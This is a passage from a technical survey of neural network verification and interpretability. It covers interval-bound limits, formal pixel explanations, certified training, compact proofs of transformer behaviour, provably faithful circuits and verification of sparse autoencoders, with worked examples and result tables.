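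Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], using five slices and δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2] and the network's interval is [−2, 1.2]. The network's upper limit is below 2 because the network only approximates f.

The network can be enormous. For an image with 784 pixels, one bump takes several thousand ReLUs, and the number of bumps depends on the grid, which has 3⁷⁸⁴ points (about 10³⁷⁴) even with only three values per pixel (0, ½ and 1). Baader and colleagues leave open how large such a network has to be.

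The function f could be a trained network that nobody understands. The theorem then guarantees a second network with almost the same outputs, whose interval bounds are nearly as good as a complete verifier's answers about the first. The function is still as complicated as before, although the second network's neurons can be described exactly, because each bump detects whether an image lies in one block of the grid. This makes the second network a huge lookup table, and a person could read any entry without learning why it is there.

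### Nearly exact is not exact

Interval bounds can't always be perfect. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, use an example with only three points: −2, 0 and 2. The middle one should get a positive score and the other two a negative score. The function 1 − |x| does this, and it is positive everywhere between −1 and 1. Written with ReLUs, it is

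1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The network's lowest output on [−0.9, 0.9] is 0.1. But interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to reach 0.9 at once, which gives a lower bound of −0.8, so the proof fails.

Mirman and colleagues show that no other ReLU network fully solves the problem. A network that is robust up to the halfway points must output 0 at both −1 and 1. They prove that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some slightly narrower box between them include that output. So every such network has a box inside (−1, 1) on which interval arithmetic can't rule out a score of 0.

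This is consistent with the earlier theorem. One network can have a proof for [−0.9, 0.9], and a larger network can have one for [−0.99, 0.99], but no single network has a proof for every such box.

The limits are stricter with only one hidden layer. Suppose the points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network has to output exactly 1 or −1 at each. Mirman and colleagues show that interval analysis can't prove such a network robust to changes of up to 0.5 around nine or more of these points, even though a robust one-hidden-layer network always exists.

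Methods with tighter bounds than intervals can handle more functions exactly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines functions of one input made of straight pieces. Intervals can be exact for those that only rise or only fall. Methods that bound each ReLU with sloping lines can also be exact for convex functions, whose slope never decreases, and methods that treat several neurons together can be exact for every function of this kind, convex or not.

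### Would training find such a network?

These theorems are about which networks exist, but training may never find the strange ones. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the first theorem to most common activation functions and proves that there is no efficient general way to build the networks that the theorem shows to exist.

Their argument concerns the problem of finding the true range of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, to within some tolerance below ½. If someone could quickly build a version of the network with nearly exact interval bounds, a single interval pass through it would give that range. But Wang and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, finding the range this closely is harder than any NP-complete problem. This worst-case result doesn't rule out a quick way to build such versions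 of ordinary image classifiers.

Certified training also uses a fixed and fairly small number of neurons, so it can't build a lookup table with 10³⁷⁴ entries. The networks it produces have quite different properties, such as sparse first-layer weights and many inactive neurons. The theorem shows that tight bounds alone don't guarantee a simple network, but it is weak evidence about the networks training produces.

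### When the explanation is empty

The problem of empty explanations applies to trained networks. A formal explanation, called a verified explanation in the last section, is minimal if removing any pixel from the fixed set would break the guarantee.

For example, take an image with three pixels, each with a value of 0.5, and a network whose margin between the correct label and the other one is

4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3.05

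The margin is 0.45 on this image. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower it by up to 0.4 through the first pixel, 0.2 through the second and 0.1 through the third.

| Pixels free to vary | Lowest margin | Is the label guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0.35 | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.15 | yes |
| x₁ | 0.05 | yes |
| x₁ and x₃ | −0.05 | no |
| x₁ and x₂ | −0.15 | no |
| all three | −0.25 | no |

Fixing x₁ alone is enough, so {x₁} is the smallest explanation. But {x₂, x₃} is also minimal, because fixing only one of those two pixels is not enough. Both explanations are correct, yet they share no pixels. Durand notes that in the worst case, the number of minimal explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

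Now suppose robustness training halves the weights but keeps the margin at 0.45, so the formula becomes 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1.3. Changing all three pixels lowers the margin by at most 0.35, so the label is guaranteed even if no pixel is held fixed, and the only minimal explanation is the empty set. The explanation no longer shows that the first pixel still has four times as much influence as the third.

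The set is empty partly because of the chosen ε. Doubling ε to 0.2 would bring back exactly the results in the table. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) recommends a larger ε in such cases. Its system, VeriX, was the first to use a neural network verifier to compute these explanations pixel by pixel for image classifiers. Whenever VeriX has to keep a pixel fixed, it also produces a changed image that gets a different label.

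In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a handwritten 2, the explanation includes parts of the stroke, as a person would expect, but also some of the dark background. They suggest that the network has to check that the pixels on the left and in the middle are dark, because otherwise the digit might be a 0 or a 3. A method that highlights only the most prominent parts of the image would miss this. So a formal explanation that isn't empty can reveal something about the network that a person might overlook.

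### Explanations of large networks

VeriX calls the verifier once for every pixel, so it is practical only on small networks. Durand points out that one MNIST network used in this line of work had only 10 hidden neurons and 92.26% accuracy.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) introduces FaVeX, a method that speeds up the search in three ways. FaVeX tests pixels in batches until a batch of one fails, then tests the rest one at a time. It reuses the case splits from the previous proof. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the previous attempt and varies only the newly added pixel. On small networks, FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than testing pixels only in batches.

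They also changed what counts as an explanation, because a verifier often runs out of time on large networks. Their new definition separates the pixels that have a counterexample from those the verifier couldn't decide, and lets the undecided pixels vary in later tests. This makes counterexamples easier to find, but it can also add a pixel to the explanation that would be irrelevant under the older definition, as in their worked example.

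The largest networks De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested had about 230,000 ReLUs and came from earlier work on certified training. They chose a larger ε than the networks had been trained for. The figures are averages over only three images per dataset.

| | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ε used in training | 0.2 | 2/255 |
| Pixels in the older kind of explanation | 452 of 784 | 731 of 1,024 |
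| Time per image | 4.0 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Pixels in the new kind of explanation | 457 | 733 |
| Of these, pixels with a counterexample | 207 | 467 |
| Time per image | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |

If the MNIST network is robust to changes of 0.2 around an image, as it was trained to be, the explanation at that distance is empty. At 0.25, the average explanation covers more than half of the image. Raising ε can therefore turn an empty explanation into one that is too long to help. The undecided pixels cause part of the problem, and a faster verifier might remove some of them. But the 207 pixels with counterexamples are still a lot for a person to make sense of, although De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban show one digit where such pixels form a recognisable change to the shape.

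### Durand's remedy

Lowering ε has the opposite effect. Durand tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with no robustness training. At ε = 1/255, the verifier freed 210 of the 1,024 pixels on average, and an attack could change the label of 174 of the 300 images when every pixel was free. At 0.25/255, the verifier freed 747 pixels on average, but the attack succeeded on only 40 images. The explanations got shorter, but for most images there was no sign that any pixel mattered.

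Durand's alternative, as the last section explained, is certified training on only the pixels with the smallest gradients. The method chooses these pixels once, after ten passes through the training data, and keeps the choice for the rest of training. It compares better with ordinary certified training at 8/255 than it did at 4/255:

| Training (ε used in training) | Test accuracy | Average pixels freed, out of 1,024 | Non-trivial explanations, out of 300 |
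|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.31% | 7 | 293 |
| Adversarial (4/255) | 82.67% | 84 | 212 |
| Adversarial (8/255) | 73.89% | 130 | 178 |
| Certified (0.5/255) | 87.19% | 134 | 299 |
| Certified (1/255) | 85.57% | 200 | 291 |
| Certified on 20% of pixels (4/255) | 87.64% | 171 | 299 |

The network trained on some of the pixels was slightly more accurate than the milder certified network and needed fewer fixed pixels. The stronger certified network needed even fewer, but was about two percentage points less accurate. Durand's method is a reasonable compromise, but its average explanation still includes more than 80% of the pixels.

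It might also preserve what a network learns to rely on early in training. If the network relies on the background by the tenth pass, the background pixels will have large gradients, and the rest of the training will still let the network use them.

### Robust for the wrong reason

A robustness proof covers only the network's labels. Nothing in it depends on how the network arrives at them.

Suppose a classifier calls a photograph a ship whenever the average blue value in the bottom half is above 0.5, and a photograph of a ship at sea has an average of 0.6. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, the average can't fall below about 0.57, so the label can't change. Interval arithmetic can prove this, and its bound is exact because all the weights are positive. The same proof works for a photograph of empty sea, which the classifier also calls a ship.

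Robustness training could even encourage a network to use the background. Suppose another classifier detects a mast by comparing a thin dark line with the sky beside it, and the line is darker by 0.05. An attacker can reverse this difference by lightening the mast by 0.03 and darkening the sky by 0.03. Certified training would therefore penalise the mast detector but not the water detector, although the mast is much better evidence of a ship.

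If nearly all the ships in the test images were also on water, certified accuracy wouldn't reveal that a network relied on the water to recognize them. A test like BlockMNIST wouldn't reveal it either. Robust networks mostly ignored the block beside the digit in that test, but the block had no connection with the label, whereas water does help predict ships.

A verifier could expose the water detector if someone used it to test a different property, that the label stays the same when the ship's pixels are fixed and each background pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier would quickly find a counterexample. But someone has to suspect the background first and mark which pixels belong to it, and interpretability research is supposed to raise that kind of suspicion.

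The extreme case is a network that computes a constant function, such as one that calls every image a 1. It is robust at any ε, and its bounds are exact. Some of Gowal and colleagues' MNIST networks seem to have ended up this way by accident, because they got stuck at 11.35% accuracy, which is exactly the share of 1s in the test set. A person can understand such a network completely, but learns nothing from it about how to recognise digits.

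### A proof without a reason

A proof may establish the right property without giving a person any reason to believe the result other than trust in the verifier. When the computed bounds are too loose, the best verifiers split the problem into cases, one unstable ReLU at a time, until every case has a positive margin.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban give the example of a small network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data. One of the proofs has three cases. In the first, one neuron is on. In the other two, it is off, and a second neuron is either on or off. A person could check the arithmetic in all three cases, but wouldn't learn why the network gave its diagnosis without knowing what the two neurons respond to. On larger networks, the verification program works on up to 2,000 cases at a time.

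If the case splits reflected something general about how a network reaches its decision, a split that helped in one proof should often help in a similar one. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban ran experiments in which consecutive proofs usually differed in only one pixel. Reusing the earlier splits made the search about 1.7 times faster on small networks but didn't help on the large certified ones. They attribute the lack of improvement to the much larger number of neurons the program can split on. This result suggests that many of the splits in a large proof are specific to that proof, although it only measures speed.

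The objection is weaker for short proofs. For example, the three-line proof in the first section gives a reason why 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is never negative: the ReLU never exceeds 2. Verification-friendly training shortens proofs by leaving fewer neurons to split on.

Even with no splits, a proof about Xiao and colleagues' small MNIST network would include lower and upper limits for each of its roughly 4,800 ReLUs. Reducing a proof to its most important neurons helps only if those neurons mean something to a person, and certified training sometimes removed meaningful parts of the object from the pictures of neurons. If researchers already knew that a neuron detected loops, they could read a split on it as "either there is a loop or there isn't", but they couldn't learn what the neuron detects from the proof itself.

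### Readable but hard to bound

The reverse can happen too, when a rule is easy to read but a verifier can't bound it tightly. The two-stroke detector in the section on interval-bound training was one example. A simpler one is the larger of two numbers, which takes a single ReLU:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

In y + ReLU(x − y), the ReLU adds the difference if x is larger and nothing otherwise, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. If both inputs are in [0, 1], the output is too. Interval arithmetic bounds y and the ReLU separately, each in [0, 1], so it gives [0, 2] for their sum.

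Sloping limits give a tighter bound, but still not the exact one. If v lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(v) is at most (v + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1.5. A complete verifier gets the exact answer by checking two cases, one where x is larger and one where y is larger.

The errors grow quickly if a network repeats the rule. To find the brightest of 1,024 pixels, a network could compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for ten rounds. A person can describe this method in a sentence, but each round doubles the upper limit from interval arithmetic, so the final interval is [0, 1,024] even though no pixel can be brighter than 1.

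Rewriting the network can't fully solve this. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network can compute max(x, y) in a way that gives exact bounds on every box, even with the tightest method that treats neurons one at a time. The construction with slices and bumps can make the bounds as close to exact as anyone likes, but the network becomes much harder to read as they tighten. To bring the bounds within 0.01 for inputs between 0 and 1, it would use 200 slices and a grid of about 40,000 points, and therefore thousands of ReLUs instead of one.

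Someone who recognised the formula as a maximum could find the exact bounds without any of this. The larger of two numbers never falls when either number rises, so its bounds on a box are its values at the lowest and highest inputs. Baader, Müller and colleagues call the exact analysis of such functions trivial. A verifier that works neuron by neuron can't use this method unless someone has first worked out what the neurons compute.

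## What happens when an interpretation itself has to be proved?

Once someone recognises that a formula computes a maximum, its exact bounds follow almost immediately. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out how small transformers pick the largest of several numbers, then used that knowledge to prove how often the networks are right. Other researchers have since tried to prove that a circuit matches the network it came from, or that an SAE stays accurate when someone rewords a sentence.

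### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no neuron layers. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

The property to prove is a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, not robustness around one image. There are only 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million), so a computer can check every one. This brute-force proof is exact and needs no understanding of the network, but adding a fifth number to each input would multiply the number of inputs to check by 64.

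Gross and colleagues used ordinary interpretability methods and found that the attention head copies whatever it attends to, and gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer. If the inputs are 5, 12, 40 and 41, for example, the 41 gets about 77% of the attention.

Part of this knowledge is enough for a much shorter proof. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that a network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, each containing only the largest number, the final number and at most one other. An even shorter proof uses the rest of the mechanism. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them.

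| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Check the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.31% | about 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The last column gives the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

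The third proof also needs a way to handle cancellation. Suppose we want the lowest value of y + (−y + 0.1z), with y and z both between −1 and 1. Bounding the two parts separately gives −1 − 1.1 = −2.1. But if we know that the second part depends mostly on y, we can move −y into the first part, where it cancels, and get the exact answer, −0.1. Gross and colleagues could regroup terms like this because their interpretation told them which parts of the network varied with which inputs. Without the regrouping, the third proof took about as much computation but guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy.

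Across 102 ways of building a proof, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. More accurate interpretations also gave better guarantees for the same amount of computation. Proofs that assumed attention depends on a single pattern gave better guarantees for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

So understanding a network can make it easier to verify. These results are weaker evidence for the reverse, because the researchers had worked out the mechanism before they wrote the proofs and did not train the networks to be easy to verify. They report learning a few details from the proofs but no qualitatively new insights.

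### Small errors that add up

According to Gross and colleagues, one main obstacle to using this approach on larger networks is that an interpretation leaves out many small effects that look like noise. A proof has to allow for these effects combining in the worst possible way. If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.3, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10.

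This happened even in the small transformers. The table that determines attention is a product of four smaller tables. Approximating the product with one simple pattern leaves only a small error. Approximating each of the four tables separately would take less computation, but the worst-case error would be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large for the proof to give a useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could follow for why such errors don't build up.

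Interval arithmetic has the same problem, and interval-bound training reduces it by removing most of the cancellation between routes, so a network trained that way might allow shorter proofs based on an interpretation. It would be easy to train the same small transformers with an interval penalty and repeat the proofs, but nobody seems to have done it.

### What a failed proof can reveal

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to judge between competing explanations. Their main networks take two rearrangements of five objects and work out the single rearrangement that has the same effect. These are the kind of networks that two research groups explained in contradictory ways, as the first section mentioned. Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed, and turned their own explanation into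 a proof as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which it prefers the right answer. The explanation implies that this margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that distance.

A wrong explanation can make the guarantee weaker but not false, because step 3 compares the explanation with the real network.

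The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 inputs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but nothing for about half. A proof based on one of the older explanations guaranteed nothing for any network.

Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks worked differently from what the explanation describes. Some, for example, lacked combinations of neurons that it requires. Among the 55 networks without such differences, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A more common test, which changes activations and measures the effect on the output, was less informative because it gave similar results even on a network that the older explanation could not fit.

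Here, attempting a proof improved the researchers' understanding by showing them which networks they had misunderstood. But a failed proof doesn't conclusively show that an explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned the older explanation into a proof, and that the explanation still describes part of what the networks do.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained a layer of ReLU neurons that earlier researchers had been able to check only by running every input. Their networks add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 59. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral equal to

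⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

where c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The cosine is highest when c is the right answer. The layer's error is then the ordinary error of estimating an area with rectangles, which a program can bound from their widths without running all 3,481 inputs.

In their comparison of interpretability methods, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they account for many of the qualities of a good explanation. The guarantee reflects how accurate the explanation is, and the proof's length reflects how simple the explanation is. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements. But so far the method has worked only on tiny networks with mathematically defined tasks, and people have had to construct the proofs by hand.

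### Has anyone trained for short proofs?

Nobody seems to have trained a network so that an interpretation of it gives a short proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shortens proofs only after a verifier has produced them. The closest attempt is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which trains a crosscoder to interpret the network and leaves the network unchanged. A crosscoder resembles an SAE but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features.

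In principle, a crosscoder could supply a proof without anyone having to write one for each task. The proof would track how far the crosscoder's version of the activations can be from the real ones, layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error

Here K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the total after four layers is 1.5 when K = 2 but 0.4 when K = 1. The Lipschitz limits discussed earlier might therefore make such proofs tighter, although the study didn't test this.

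Part of the new error arises because the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, so the effects of other features on that neuron count as error. The researchers penalized those effects in the crosscoder's training loss. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature's share of the total effect on a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder rebuilt the activations almost as accurately as before. With a mild penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the model performance that the crosscoder could recover, compared with 10% without the penalty.

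This study also measured how well the labels people usually give features would work. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to decide which new examples matched.

| Crosscoder | Matching examples recognised | Non-matching examples rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 91% |
| With a strong penalty | 88% | 92% |

So training for a better proof neither improved nor damaged the labels. The test was fairly easy, because it compared examples that activated a feature strongly with examples that didn't activate it at all. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, the strong penalty also halved the share of the model's performance that the crosscoder could recover.

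The penalty did make one aspect of the model easier to follow, because a single feature explains more of each neuron's behaviour. The proof's error term also helped find related features. When the researchers grouped features that interacted strongly, a language model correctly picked which of five candidates belonged to a group 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The bounds are informative within a single layer of neurons but still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. The results so far suggest that training an interpretation to be easier to prove can simplify the account of how features interact without making the features' meanings clearer.

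### Circuits that provably match the network

A circuit may reproduce a network's behaviour on the inputs that researchers try and fail on others very close to them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to rule this out for small image networks. They consider two guarantees:

- **Agreement over a region:** for every input in a perturbation region, the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output.
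- **Robustness to patching:** researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it, which they call patching. The circuit's output has to stay within the tolerance for every combination of replacement values that inputs in the region could produce.

To check the first guarantee, the method places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gives both the same input, and uses α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It leaves a component out only if the verifier can prove that the rest still agrees with the full network.

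The standard method runs the same search but checks only sampled inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared the two methods on handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and images from a taxiing aircraft. The components were neurons for the digits. For the other images, they were convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image.

| Images | Components, standard search | Robust, standard search | Components, proved | Time per proved circuit |
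|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits were robust by construction. They were only 2% to 26% larger on average, but took minutes to find instead of less than a second. The results for patching were similar. Circuits found by replacing the other activations with zeros or averages passed the stricter test in 33% to 63% of cases. On MNIST, the circuits with a guarantee were slightly smaller than those without one.

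These results are a reason to distrust a circuit tested only on samples. They don't show whether a person can understand a proved circuit, because Hadad and colleagues did not examine what its neurons or filters respond to.

### A minimal circuit may not be the only one

Hadad and colleagues also try to guarantee that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary. They illustrate the difficulty with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

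x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six with the same operation. Everything except the first x₂ cancels, so the output is x₂.

| Components in the circuit | In what sense is it minimal? |
|---|---|
| First five | Removing the first component breaks it, but it has unnecessary parts |
| First, second and third | Removing any one component breaks it, but the second and third can go together |
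| Second and fourth | No smaller part of it works |
| First | No other circuit that works is smaller |

The last two circuits are both correct and contain nothing unnecessary, but they suggest different explanations. One copies x₂, while the other combines x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂ so that x₁ cancels. As with the minimal sets of pixels in the previous section, proving that an explanation is minimal doesn't prove that it is the only one.

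If adding components never breaks a working circuit, removing components one at a time is guaranteed to end at a circuit like the one in the third row of the table. Without that condition, the search may or may not end at one. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if a circuit must have both guarantees, the replacement values cover at least the same inputs, and any mixture of possible activations also counts as possible. A component added to the circuit then takes a value the patching guarantee already allowed for.

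None of this tests whether verification-friendly training helps. Researchers could use the published *CTBENCH* networks to test this by searching for provable circuits in ordinary, adversarially trained and certified networks of similar accuracy. Certified training would probably make the search faster. Smaller circuits would be more interesting, but only if their components had clear functions and weren't just the few neurons still active.

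### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

A circuit can also change when researchers use slightly different examples to find it. Drori's repeated pruning, described in the section on sparse weights, showed how much circuits can vary even with the same model and task. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find circuits that are guaranteed to stay the same under small changes to the examples. The researchers delete a random selection of the examples, run an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this many times. A component goes into the final circuit only if nearly all the runs include it.

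If each run deletes an example with probability p, and more than a share τ of runs must agree, the decision about a component stays the same after up to

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, deletions or replacements, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for instance, r is 5. The guarantee is statistical, because the method estimates the level of agreement from a limited number of runs.

Requiring stability also improved the circuits. In one example, the circuit for recognising an African crocodile kept neurons that responded to teeth but left out one that responded to birds. On unusual images, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate and used up to 41% fewer neurons than the standard ones. In GPT-2 Small, they used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. These figures are the best cases, but they suggest that requiring proof can remove accidental details from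 an explanation without changing the network. The guarantee doesn't show that the network uses the circuit, since a method could make the same mistake on every selection of examples.

### Training an SAE for a verifier

The closest direct test in language models is *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), which studies SAEs and transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features at a time, but it imitates what a layer of neurons does instead of rebuilding existing activations. People usually read the features as if they were part of the language model, so an SAE or transcoder that doesn't match the model can mislead them.

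Ladner and Althoff replace words in a sentence with synonyms, record the model's activations for each version, and draw a box around them. A verifier then bounds how far the SAE's output can be from the model's activations anywhere in the box. This is stricter than testing the reworded sentences, because the box also contains activations that no sentence produces.

Their main example is a request about how to "culture a sample", with "someone" changed to "somebody". They searched the box around these versions and found activations for which all four biology-related features dropped out of the eight strongest. A person who relied on those features could miss a dangerous request. But the search did not show that the reworded sentence itself has this effect.

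They then retrained an SAE for the middle of GPT-2, adding a loss term that penalized the size of the set of possible errors. This is much like certified training, except that it changes the SAE rather than GPT-2. The bound on the SAE's error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9.

The bound didn't always improve. In a separate experiment, Ladner and Althoff trained and tested SAEs with the same allowed change in every activation. The table gives the median error bound.

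| Allowed change | Original SAE | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |

For the smallest changes, the original SAE had a much better bound than the retrained one. Retraining also made the SAE somewhat less accurate on the original sentences. Even after the 90% improvement in the main experiment, the median bound was about 50, while the box of reworded activations for a typical test sentence extended only about 0.7 in its widest direction. The real error may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that the SAE closely follows the model.

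The features also remained unstable. A stable feature would stay among the 20 strongest for a sentence throughout the box, and the verifier could prove this for only two or three of the 20, though the true number could be higher. Ladner and Althoff think this is partly because GPT-2 is itself unstable, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. If so, retraining the SAE can't fully solve the problem, and the language model would have to become more robust too.

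### Are fewer active features easier to understand?

Ladner and Althoff describe the retrained SAEs as "more sparse and thus interpretable". Reading 14 features instead of 74 saves time, but they did not test whether the features were easier to describe or whether their descriptions were more accurate. Retraining can also change what a feature responds to, so labels written for the original SAE may no longer be correct.

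The count of 13.9 also applies only to the original sentence. Across the whole box, an average of 5,569 features could become active, compared with 8,433 before retraining. A more restricted adjustment of the SAE reduced this average to 4,384, but had 143.8 features active on the original sentence, almost twice as many as before retraining. Training for a verifier therefore doesn't necessarily make an SAE sparser.

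Some of the missing features may have been useful. A feature that is off throughout the box adds nothing to the set of possible errors, so this training may tend to switch features off, much as interval-bound training does with neurons. Ladner and Althoff warn that an SAE with too few features might never represent something dangerous that the model has detected.

Ladner and Althoff also show why stable features aren't enough. If an SAE had large built-in constants that kept the same harmless features active for every input, its 20 strongest features would all survive any rewording but reveal nothing about the model. Such an SAE would fail the test of matching the model's activations, at least across different sentences, so Ladner and Althoff require both stable features and matching activations.

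An SAE could still match the model perfectly without being readable. GPT-2 has 768 activations at each position, and an SAE could copy each one with two features, one for positive values and one for negative values. It would have no error, but a person would be looking at the same activations as before. A limit on active features would rule out this SAE, because it would have about 768 active at once. But even a stable, accurate and sparse SAE could have features that nobody can describe, so their meaning needs a separate test.

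A simple first step would be to repeat the crosscoder study's label test on the original and retrained SAEs, ideally with examples that almost match a description. Good scores wouldn't settle the question, because other researchers have found that SAEs for language models with random weights can score about as well as SAEs for trained models. People would also need to use the labels to predict how the model responds to reworded sentences.

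Some designs that keep features sparse also make verification harder. The SAE that Ladner and Althoff tested for Llama 3.2 1B keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. After a single synonym replacement, the verifier typically couldn't determine whether 5,336 of the features would be among those 32. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the number rose to 131,037, nearly every feature. Some SAEs for Google's Gemma models instead switch a feature on abruptly once it passes a threshold, which also loosens the bounds. GPT-2's SAE uses ordinary ReLUs and was easier to verify, although it had more features active at once.
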